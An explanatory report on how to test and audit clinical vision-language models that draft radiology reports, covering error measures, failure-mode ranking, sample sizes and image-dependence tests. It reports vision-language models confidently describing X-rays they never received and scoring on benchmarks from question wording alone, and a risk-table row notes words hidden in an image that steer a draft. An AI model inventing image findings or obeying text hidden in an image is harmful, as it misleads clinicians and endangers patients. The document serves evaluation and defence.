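# Reliability and Auditability Requirements for Clinical Vision-Language Models

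## What a clinical vision-language model does and what an audit of it must show

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. In medicine, the image may be an X-ray, a CT scan, a photograph of skin or a slide of tissue. The output may be an answer to a doctor's question or a draft of the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Developers seldom build such a system from scratch. Many start from a foundation model, a large general model that often belongs to another company, and train it further on medical images paired with doctors' reports on them.

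Clinical vision-language models (VLMs) are attractive mostly because they could save labour. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the volume of medical imaging is growing faster than the number of radiologists, and that some patients wait a long time for a reading. Use of VLMs is still limited. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found that most of the impressive results came from retrospective studies, often small ones. Before a hospital relies on a VLM, somebody has to establish how often and in what circumstances it errs, and whether anyone outside the company that made it can check. How to do that depends a good deal on how the model turns an image into text.

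### From the scanner to the draft report

Thirunavukarasu and colleagues sort VLMs into four designs, which overlap in practice. Contrastive models learn to place an image and its matching text close together in a shared numerical space. Masking models learn by filling in hidden parts of an image or caption. Generative models produce whole texts or images piece by piece. The fourth design joins an image encoder, which turns pixels into lists of numbers, to an existing language model. MedGemma, Google's family of medical models that anyone can download, uses this design. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes it in enough detail to follow one X-ray through it.

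Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with fever and a cough. The X-ray machine produces a greyscale image, often more than 2,000 pixels on a side, and sends it to the hospital's image archive, where the drafting software picks it up. The software shrinks the image to 896 by 896 pixels. An encoder with about 400 million parameters (numbers set during training) then divides it into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. A pooling step averages the lists for neighbouring patches until 256 lists remain. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) describes this step for Gemma 3, the general model on which MedGemma is built. Each of these 256 "image tokens" corresponds roughly to a square 56 pixels wide in the shrunken image.

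The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that resizing images to a fixed input size can make small objects disappear. To address this, Gemma 3 can cut large images into crops and encode each crop separately. Whether a product does this matters to a radiologist looking for a hairline fracture, because no later step can recover detail lost in resizing.

A linear projection connects the image tokens to the language model. It multiplies each token by a table of learned weights to give it the length that the language model uses for words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this step for the Gemma family. The 256 image tokens then join the same sequence as the tokens of the written instruction, which are words or fragments of words.

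From there the language model works as it would on text alone. It computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which in MedGemma has 262,000 entries, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Viper-F1* (2025), which describes another VLM, gives the standard formula. In words:

p(report | image, prompt) = p(token 1 | image, prompt) × p(token 2 | image, prompt, token 1) × …

A setting called temperature controls how the program selects each token. At zero, it always takes the most probable token. At higher values, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same X-ray can yield two different drafts. The formula also shows why fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. Each token depends on the earlier tokens as well as the image, and radiology reports are full of stock phrases. Once the draft contains "no pleural", "effusion" is a likely next word whatever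 the X-ray shows, and the program will write a polished report even if it never receives the image. A radiologist then edits and signs the draft.

Other products depart from this design in ways an auditor would need to know. Harrison.ai's drafting software takes in earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports along with the new image, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In AIRead, one of five chest X-ray models in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), the encoder first marks suspicious regions and sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and the language model writes the report from those. Some recent general models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, feeds patches of pixels straight into the language model, as *What Does the Visual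 Encoder Buy?* (2026) explains.

CT scans and tissue slides are too big to give to a model whole. For MedGemma 1.5, Google's developers limited a CT query to 85 slices, sampled at equal distances when the scan had more, and a tissue slide to 126 randomly chosen patches (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Anyone investigating why a model missed a tumour would need to know whether the tumour was in the sample.

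For now, an audit has to work mainly from the outside, by changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs, because methods for reading a model's reasons from its internals are still limited. Yang and colleagues tried such a method on Gemma 3. They trained a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network and traced which internal features contributed to a given output. However, the replacement only approximates the original, and human experts had to identify each circuit by hand.

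### Why nobody can test every case

Earlier imaging AI has a fixed output. A typical product looks for one condition and returns a score between 0 and 1, or draws a box around a suspicious spot. Testing it is laborious but conceptually simple. Testers collect X-rays with and without the condition, run the product on all of them, and count the errors. If a product looks for four conditions, they need a separate count for each.

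A draft report has no such list. Sixty-one findings, each present or absent, already allow 2^61 combinations, more than two quintillion, without counting where each finding lies, how severe it is or whether it has grown. Palmer reports that drafting tools could identify thousands of findings. Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one "would be infeasible". In an August 2026 discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly wrote of generative devices that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large".

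The input is just as open-ended, and two doctors will phrase the same question differently. Google's developers found that changing the prompt sometimes significantly affected MedGemma 1.5's benchmark scores. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of model, prompt, settings and patient population.

A chest X-ray does not always have a single correct report to grade against. Two correct reports may share hardly a sentence, so people have to do the grading. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the published version of the five-model comparison, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists, who did not know which reports came from a model and which from a colleague, rated each report for diagnostic quality, clinical acceptability, invented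 findings and clarity of language. Grading this carefully is slow and can cover only a sample of reports. How an audit chooses that sample deserves as much scrutiny as the score.

### Counting the errors

The old measures still apply to any single finding, once someone has read each draft and recorded whether it mentions that finding. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 show a pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung and may collapse it).

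| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Draft does not report it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of unaffected patients that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 drafts that are right, is 89.5%. This measure is misleading because a program that never mentioned a pneumothorax would score 95% and miss every patient who had one. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage. It is 85% for the system in the table and 50% for the program that never mentions the condition.

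In the top row, 95 of the 135 drafts that report a pneumothorax are wrong, even though the specificity is 90%. The condition is rare in this sample, so even a modest error rate among patients without it produces more false reports than true ones. Report drafting makes the problem worse because every possible finding is another chance of a false alarm. If a system could mention 61 findings, with a specificity of 99% for each and independent errors, about 46% of entirely normal X-rays would get a draft with at least one false finding (1 − 0.99^61). Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the arithmetic supports what Sham Sokka of the imaging company DeepHealth told Palmer, that single-finding tools could concentrate on sensitivity, while report generation has to be highly specific too.

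A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the X-rays to which it assigns an 80% chance of pneumothorax, about 80% should have one; if only 60% do, it is overconfident. Auditors can check the scores from older detectors this way. A sentence drafted by a vision-language model usually expresses confidence with a word such as "probable" or "possible" instead of a number. The model's token probabilities can't readily replace that number because they measure how likely a word is to come next in a report. Before testing calibration, an auditor must decide what probability a word like "probable" should stand for.

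### Reliability and auditability

*Reliability* means acceptable performance across stated conditions. Somebody has to set the threshold, perhaps a minimum sensitivity for each dangerous finding, and specify the conditions, such as adults or children, portable or fixed machines, and this hospital or any hospital. *Auditability* means that an outsider can test the system's behaviour and reconstruct a particular answer afterwards. A system can easily have one of these properties without the other.

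MedGemma 1.5 is auditable to an unusual degree. Anyone can download its weights, set the temperature to zero and run it on X-rays of their own choosing. An outsider can also compare it with the previous version, and the comparison is instructive. By Google's own figures for the 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease rose from 64.9% to 76.8%, while the score on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. Yet Google's developers do not present the model as reliable enough for patients; they write that nobody should deploy it without clinical fine-tuning. (Even here the openness has limits. The training data include some 600,000 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system that outsiders cannot inspect.)

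The drafting model at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago is the opposite case. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 X-ray readings in live care in which radiologists worked with the model's drafts. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who rated the reports found no change in clinical accuracy or text quality. This is decent evidence of reliability under one health system's conditions, but it is evidence about radiologists working with drafts, and they may have corrected many errors before signing. The figures may be entirely right, but all fourteen authors worked at Northwestern, and outsiders have to take the results on trust. The published averages don't let them test the model on a new X-ray or find out why a particular draft read as it did.

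A hospital that builds on another company's model can lose the ability to audit it, even if the hospital changes nothing itself. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues warn that suppliers may change such models without notice or discontinue them. If the supplier replaces the model in May, nobody can rerun a case from March on the model that answered it.

### What is in use in late 2026

Three kinds of system are in circulation, and their legal standing differs more than their marketing suggests. The first is detection software built on a foundation model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that DeepHealth received FDA clearance in September 2026 for Chest XRay, which detects and localizes four categories of abnormality. European customers already use a version with the CE mark, the European sign of conformity, for more than 2.8 million examinations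 a year. Although the underlying model is new, the software's output is still fixed in form, so existing count-based measures can be used to test it.

Report-drafting tools are at a different regulatory stage. In March 2026, Cognita's chest X-ray model became the first generative model in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, according to *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026). Aidoc's First Read, which also drafts report text from chest X-rays (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026), received the designation in June, specifically for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November. It also reported that, across 14 important findings, its drafts contained an average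 of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That figure is a sensitivity measured on missed cases and does not measure how many findings the drafts invented.

A device with breakthrough designation must still meet the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness before anyone may market it. The designation gives the company more frequent contact with the agency and priority in review. By 30 June 2026 the agency had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of those devices had received marketing authorization, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page. (Some designations are recent, so the eventual share will be higher.) The authorized devices include Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise and an Aidoc product that flags urgent CT scans. A buyer could easily mistake either for the same company's drafting tool, especially since Aidoc's First Read shares its underlying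 architecture with the company's cleared CT product, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any generative imaging device. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. In its November announcement, Harrison.ai described its drafting device as investigational only. Palmer reports that some American practices use drafting tools on current patients, but under research protocols that an ethics board has approved.

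The remaining kind is the general chatbot. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes an expert who says that software that analyses medical images directly is still a regulated device in the United States. But MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. A doctor or patient can upload an X-ray to one and get a fluent reading within seconds. Machine-written readings may therefore influence care even at a hospital that has bought no generative imaging tool, with no stored prompt, model version or output for anyone to examine afterwards.

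## Choosing which failures to test, and how many cases the tests need

A report drafter can fail in more ways than anyone has time to test. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) gives device manufacturers a standard method for choosing among them. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it distinguishes a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, from a *hazardous situation*, in which someone is exposed to a hazard. A draft that omits a pneumothorax is a hazard. The hazardous situation begins when a hurried radiologist relies on the draft, and harm follows if the lung collapses further before anyone treats it. The same error can therefore be serious in one hospital and trivial in another, depending on who checks the draft and how soon.

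ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. Companion guidance on machine learning, published in June 2026 (ISO, 2026), does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that auditors can borrow for a system that drafts reports. It centres on *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineering technique in which a team maps a process, lists the foreseeable failures at each step and ranks them. The paper's worked example is a hip-fracture detector, so the procedure needs some additions for a system that writes free text.

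### From the intended use to a list of failures

The audit starts from the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, on which patients and by which users. For a hypothetical drafter it might read: "Drafts the findings section of a report on a frontal chest X-ray of an adult, for a radiologist who views the X-ray and edits the draft before signing." The word "adult" excludes children from the patients to test, but an auditor should still ask what happens when the model receives a child's X-ray. The phrase "before signing" means that a radiologist checks the draft before it is used in the patient's care. That check is missing if an emergency doctor reads the unsigned draft overnight. ISO 14971 calls this *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour.

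Liu and colleagues also ask auditors to state the intended impact, such as faster reports, and to name any event so severe that it should never happen. Their example is surgery on the wrong limb. For a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, the equivalent might be a chest drain placed on the wrong side.

The team then follows one X-ray from the request to the signed report. A doctor types a few words of history, which may be wrong or belong to another patient. The radiographer may blur the image or misplace the marker that shows left and right. The archive may send the wrong file or an empty one. A product that also uses earlier images and clinical context, such as the model in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), can fetch the wrong earlier image or repeat a mistake from an old report. The model may then omit, invent or misplace a finding. Finally, the radiologist may accept the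 error because of automation bias.

Some failures on such a list arise outside the model's reading of the image. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues ran software that used the model's drafts to flag unexpected, urgent pneumothoraces. Six flagged X-rays did not meet the software's criteria for priority, because the patient's location and earlier readings had reached the health record late. Testing the model alone on a folder of X-rays could not have found these errors.

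The final draft of ISO's machine-learning guidance (2026) calls for people who understand model development, hospital IT, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow. The guidance excludes generative AI, but listing the failures to test in a clinical vision-language model takes the same expertise.

Even a good team will leave some failures off its list of what to test. In the hip-fracture audit that Liu and colleagues describe, the auditor looked through the detector's errors one by one and noticed many hips with abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. The team should therefore revisit its list after the first round of testing.

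### Grading harm separately from accuracy

To rank the failures, the team has to judge how much each could hurt a patient, and accuracy is a poor substitute for that judgement. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025) tested five general models and five neuroradiologists on 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a free teaching library. Each case had one to four images and a very short history. Two raters marked a diagnosis as harmful if it would delay treatment of a time-critical condition, confuse a benign lesion with a malignant one, or lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure.

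| | Most probable diagnosis correct | Diagnosis harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (mean) | 86.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35% | 28% |
| OpenAI o1 | 27% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Grok-2-vision | 9% | 45% |

OpenAI o1 was the second most accurate model, but its diagnosis was harmful in 37 of the 100 cases, more than for any other model except Grok-2-vision. In 21 of those 37 cases, o1 confused benign and malignant disease. A buyer who chose o1 over Llama for its accuracy would have got three more correct diagnoses per 100 patients but also seven more harmful ones, although with 100 cases, differences of this size could be due to chance.

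The percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, since the team tested these models in January and February 2025. Caution is also warranted because a neuroradiologist had picked images that clearly showed the disease, which probably made the task easier, and because the raters knew which answers came from people. The neuroradiologists' harm rate is also slightly higher than their error rate of 13.8%, which is odd unless some correct diagnoses counted as harmful. Still, grading harm separately would be worth copying even if every figure changed.

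Radiologists can grade misses with RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology developed for peer review. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 marks an understandable miss, and 3 an unacceptable one. The letter "b" marks a miss as clinically significant, so 3b is the worst grade. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, 3b grades made up 13.9% of ratings for the radiologists' own reports and between 5.3% and 43.0% for the five models. Lingshu had the highest 3b rate but also wrote some of the clearest prose, with 88.0% of its clarity ratings good or excellent.

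RADPEER penalizes missed findings, so a model can improve its score by mentioning everything. MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports. One MedGemma report described lung compressed by a large pneumothorax as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. An audit needs a second grade for false findings and the tests or treatment they could lead to.

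### Rating the failures of a chest X-ray drafter

In the usual form of FMEA, the team scores each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time, then multiplies the scores into a *risk priority number*. The hip-fracture audit used four-point scales. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and a 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditor left out detection because most failures in that workflow were about equally hard to notice. An audit of a drafter should include detection, because the radiologist is looking at the same X-ray and will catch some errors much more easily than others. A detection score of 4 means that the radiologist would probably not notice the error.

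The scores below are illustrative and apply to a hospital where a radiologist views every X-ray before signing the report. Another team could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Failure mode | How it might appear | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | When to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored image | The draft follows the request ("cough, ?pneumonia") whatever the X-ray shows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 | Before use |
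| Missing or wrong image | The file is blank or another patient's, and a fluent normal report appears | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | Before use |
| Invented finding | An effusion that is not there, or "unchanged" with no earlier X-ray | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 | Common findings before use, rare ones by monitoring |
| Missed urgent finding | No mention of a pneumothorax | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 | Before use |
| Wrong side | A right pneumothorax becomes a left one | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | Before use |
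| Instability to wording | A rephrased request changes the findings | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 | Before use |
| Performance loss at a new site | More misses on the hospital's portable X-rays | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 | Before use on local cases, then by monitoring |
| Misplaced confidence | "No pneumothorax" when the X-ray is equivocal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | Urgent findings before use, the rest by monitoring |
| Tampered input | Words hidden in the image steer the draft | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 | Small test before use, plus control over image sources |

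Published audits give a rough basis for some of the occurrence scores. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that five models lost only about 25% of their accuracy on a medical benchmark when blank images replaced the real ones, which means that much of their original score did not depend on the images. In the neuroradiology comparison, the models named the wrong region or side in 26% to 53% of cases and repeatedly confused right and left. Misplaced confidence appeared at Northwestern, where the flagging system missed nine urgent pneumothoraces. In eight of them, the radiologist had called the finding small, suspected or uncertain, while the model's draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* warns that overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations.

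Evaluators need to define invented findings before scoring them, because studies use different definitions. In the five-model comparison, a "hallucination" meant information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a reference to an earlier image. Rates ranged from 0.3% to 17.4%. A pneumothorax reported in a healthy lung counted as a false positive, not a hallucination. Meddeb and colleagues defined a hallucinated finding as that kind of non-existent abnormality, so a hospital can't directly compare the two sets of rates.

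Tampering is the hardest risk to score. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, argue that models that can read words in an image are open to attack unless the software treats those words as untrusted. The frequency of attacks depends on whether somebody wants to make one, so past frequency is little help in predicting it. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), a guide to applying ISO 14971, covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The cautious course is to rank them by severity alone.

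The team should sort all the failures by severity and use the risk priority number only to order failures of similar severity. Liu and colleagues stress that the number only ranks risks and does not measure safety, and they warn against using it as a threshold. Multiplying the scores also hides differences in severity. Tampering scores 4 × 1 × 3 = 12, and so would a clumsy phrase that appeared several times a day and often went unnoticed by the radiologist (1 × 4 × 3), but hospitals would not treat the two as equal.

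### What has to come before the first patient

Monitoring can replace a test only when routine work will reveal the failure before it has hurt many people. An invented effusion usually meets this condition because the radiologist sees no fluid and deletes the sentence. If the hospital stores both the draft and the final report, as Northwestern does, it can count these deletions. Clumsy language and most poorly chosen hedges also meet the condition.

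If both the model and the radiologist miss a pneumothorax, the stored reports match and nothing looks wrong until the patient gets worse. Formal corrections are too rare to help much in detecting these misses. Northwestern's radiologists added a correction to 16 of 11,980 reports before they had the model and to 17 of 11,980 with it. The similar rates are reassuring, but counts this small would hardly reveal a modest rise in missed findings.

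Radiologists cannot detect other failures because each sees only one draft. They cannot tell from it whether a different phrasing would have removed a finding, or whether a blank image would have produced the same text. A tester can check both in an afternoon by running the model again. Testing should cover these failures before use, because monitoring will not find them and the tests are quick. A new site also needs to test local cases, because a fall in sensitivity is visible only across hundreds of drafts. Liu and colleagues say that developers should let users run such local tests, even if the developers keep the model secret.

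Few published studies have tested whether medical VLMs rely on the image or are well calibrated. In *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026) screened 516 records and found 34 peer-reviewed studies that examined at least one aspect of a medical VLM's trustworthiness; they tracked another 29 preprints separately. Of the 34, fourteen tested robustness, nine tested hallucination, five used any control for whether the model relied on the image, and two addressed calibration. The review excluded studies that reported accuracy alone, so these shares are presumably lower in the whole literature. Sadanandan and colleagues propose an eight-item Minimum Trustworthiness Evaluation Checklist (MiTEC) for authors, reviewers and regulators. A hospital could use it to find gaps in a manufacturer's evidence, but would still have to rank the failures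 for its own workflow.

A radiologist with a backlog of unread X-rays might object, with some evidence, that lists like these keep useful tools from patients. Besides the faster documentation at Northwestern, the pneumothorax flags there were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists' calls to the clinical team came after 24.5 minutes. The flags ran silently, so no patient has yet benefited. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited a model's drafts wrote reports with a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for colleagues who worked without drafts. In the five-model comparison, AIRead had fewer serious misses than the radiologists, but two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company that makes it, and a national strike of junior doctors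 had overloaded the radiologists for part of the period.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* describes FMEA as effective but resource-intensive and heavily reliant on expert judgement. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* reports that few healthcare providers have adopted such methods, and cites shortages of time, staff and expertise.

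This is a good argument against testing every finding that a drafter might mention, one after another, before anyone may use it, but a much weaker one against testing the handful of failures at the top of the table. The tests for blank images, rephrased requests and wrong sides can all use the same few hundred X-rays. Collecting enough cases of rare, urgent conditions takes more time. A hospital can often find them in its archive, or gather them in a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases without showing its output to the treating clinicians. If the hospital can't find enough cases of a condition, it can narrow the intended use and tell radiologists not to rely on the drafts for that condition.

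### How many cases

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers need a run of successes so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a single failure. For small rates, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n cases with no failures.

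When testing for missed findings, a case is a patient who has the condition. If 1% of X-rays show the condition, collecting 299 cases takes about 30,000 consecutive X-rays.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no miss | Consecutive X-rays if 1% show the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

The last column gives averages, so a hospital that wanted to be 95% sure of collecting 299 cases would have to plan for nearly 33,000 X-rays.

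Real conditions are often rarer than 1%. Among 97,651 radiographs at Northwestern, only 33 showed a pneumothorax that met the criteria for an urgent flag and led to a call. At that rate, collecting 299 cases would take about 885,000 radiographs, or roughly two years of work for a system of 12 hospitals. The software flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 72.7%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 56% to 85%. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* included only nine emergency patients with a pneumothorax. A model that caught all nine could still miss more than a quarter of pneumothoraces in the long run. None of the five models reported the single case of pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen, often from a perforated bowel), but one case is too few to establish a miss rate.

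False alarms are much easier to study because healthy patients are plentiful. In the same comparison, radiologists read 156 of the 478 X-rays as normal. At that rate, a tester would need about 920 X-rays to get 299 normal ones.

Testers can avoid the long wait by searching the archive for past cases of the rare condition. This works for measuring sensitivity, but testers cannot use the resulting sample to tell what share of the drafts' alarms would be false in ordinary use, because the condition is far too common in it. An archive search also tends to miss subtle cases that nobody diagnosed at the time, though later CT scans can reveal some of them. The cases must also be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient with a chest drain are much closer to one case than to ten, and so is one X-ray run with ten different prompts.

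Requiring zero failures is strict, because one unlucky case would make a good system fail the test. A test plan can instead allow one or two failures. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 473 cases if the plan allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

For many findings a 1% miss rate is out of reach for people as well as machines, and the sensible question is whether sensitivity exceeds some lower mark. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

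n = [(1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b))) ÷ (b − a)]²

where a is the pass mark and b is the sensitivity that the system really has. The constants set a 5% risk of passing a system that is only as good as the mark and a 20% risk of failing one as good as b. With a pass mark of 90% and a true sensitivity of 95%, the test needs about 184 cases. If the true sensitivity is 92%, it needs about 1,300. A manufacturer whose product barely clears the mark will need a very large study to prove it.

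### Fixing the pass mark first

This arithmetic assumes that the testers chose the pass mark, the number of cases and the definition of a failure before they saw any results. According to ISO's final draft, test results could influence the acceptance criteria if developers set those criteria at the end.

MedGemma's results in the five-model comparison show how easily that could happen. It had more 3b misses than the radiologists (16.8% against 13.9%), a statistically significant difference. Its rate of all clinically significant misses, including the understandable ones, was 27.9% against 30.3%, which was not a significant difference. Fewer of its reports were acceptable as written or after minor revision (71.4% against 74.3%), but about as many were acceptable as written (42.9% against 43.5%). The study reported all four comparisons. Depending on whether it wanted the model, a hospital could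 cite only the second and fourth to claim that MedGemma performed as well as radiologists, or only the first and third to claim that it performed worse.

Extending a test after a failure also weakens it, though less obviously. Suppose testers plan 299 cases but continue to 473 if they see one failure, because 473 is the correct number for a test that allows one failure. This gives the system a second chance to pass, so a system with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Dropping the failed case as "atypical" is worse. Testers may have good reasons to exclude a case, such as a corrupted file, but they should write those reasons down before the test.

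One way to set the pass mark is to work back from the harm. If a hospital takes 30,000 chest X-rays a year and 300 of them show a pneumothorax, a drafter with 90% sensitivity would omit 30. If radiologists catch nine in ten of those omissions, three patients a year will have a signed report that omits their collapsed lung. Whether three is acceptable depends on how many the same radiologists miss without the drafter, and many hospitals do not know. Liu and colleagues point out that outside a few screening programmes, hospitals do not routinely monitor how accurate human readers are. A hospital may therefore have to measure its own radiologists' accuracy before it can set a fair pass mark for the drafter.

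The plan should also state what happens when a system fails. For devices already in use, Liu and colleagues recommend that everyone concerned agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital withdraws the device at once. If the decision is left until the system fails, radiologists who have come to depend on its drafts will find it much harder to make.

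## Testing whether the answers depend on the image

A model that ignores the X-ray and bases its draft on the doctor's request will often be right, because doctors often ask about conditions their patients do have. A tester who only counts correct answers can therefore miss that the model ignored the image. The tester has to measure *image dependence* directly, which is how much an answer changes, in the right direction, when the image changes.

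### How a model can score well from the question alone

The simplest way for a model to score well without using the image is to always give the most common answer, such as "yes" on a test where most correct answers are "yes". Similarly, a program that never mentions a rare condition can have high accuracy. A trained model can also learn more specific patterns, such as that a particular finding is nearly always present when a question mentions it.

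The wording of the options can also give away the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a series of stress tests from Microsoft Research, used 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. Given only the text, GPT-5 chose correctly among five options 37.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. As the testers replaced more of the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, the score fell, reaching 20.0% once all four were new. The original wrong options had evidently helped GPT-5 find the answer, perhaps because they resembled it or because GPT-5 had met the same set of options in training.

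Leaks of that kind are likely because many test questions are on the open web, where developers collect training data. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two benchmarks, even though the model received no images.

Sometimes the text contains the answer. On cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. Clinicians rated these cases as mostly solvable from the written history, so a doctor might also do well without the images. The score is fair, but it provides little evidence that GPT-5 can read images.

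### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford asked leading models of late 2025 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. In one example, GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report with normal findings. The team also told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each type of image. Its answers leaned towards disease and often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma.

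GPT-5 did the grading in the main experiment, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which measured the same behaviour in other models, reports that human checks showed both of its automated judges had overestimated the rate.

The Stanford team then ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. This ratio isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy, even though it depended on the images completely.

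Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training had exposed the model to the benchmark's question patterns, which the radiologists presumably had not studied. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can score high on ReXVQA without reading an X-ray, but much weaker evidence about how other models reached their scores.

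GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Testers who tell a model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much it can score from the text.

### Cleaning the benchmark

The remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, B-Clean, works on any existing benchmark:

1. Every candidate model answers all the questions without images, and the prompt does not mention that they are missing.
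2. The tester deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly.
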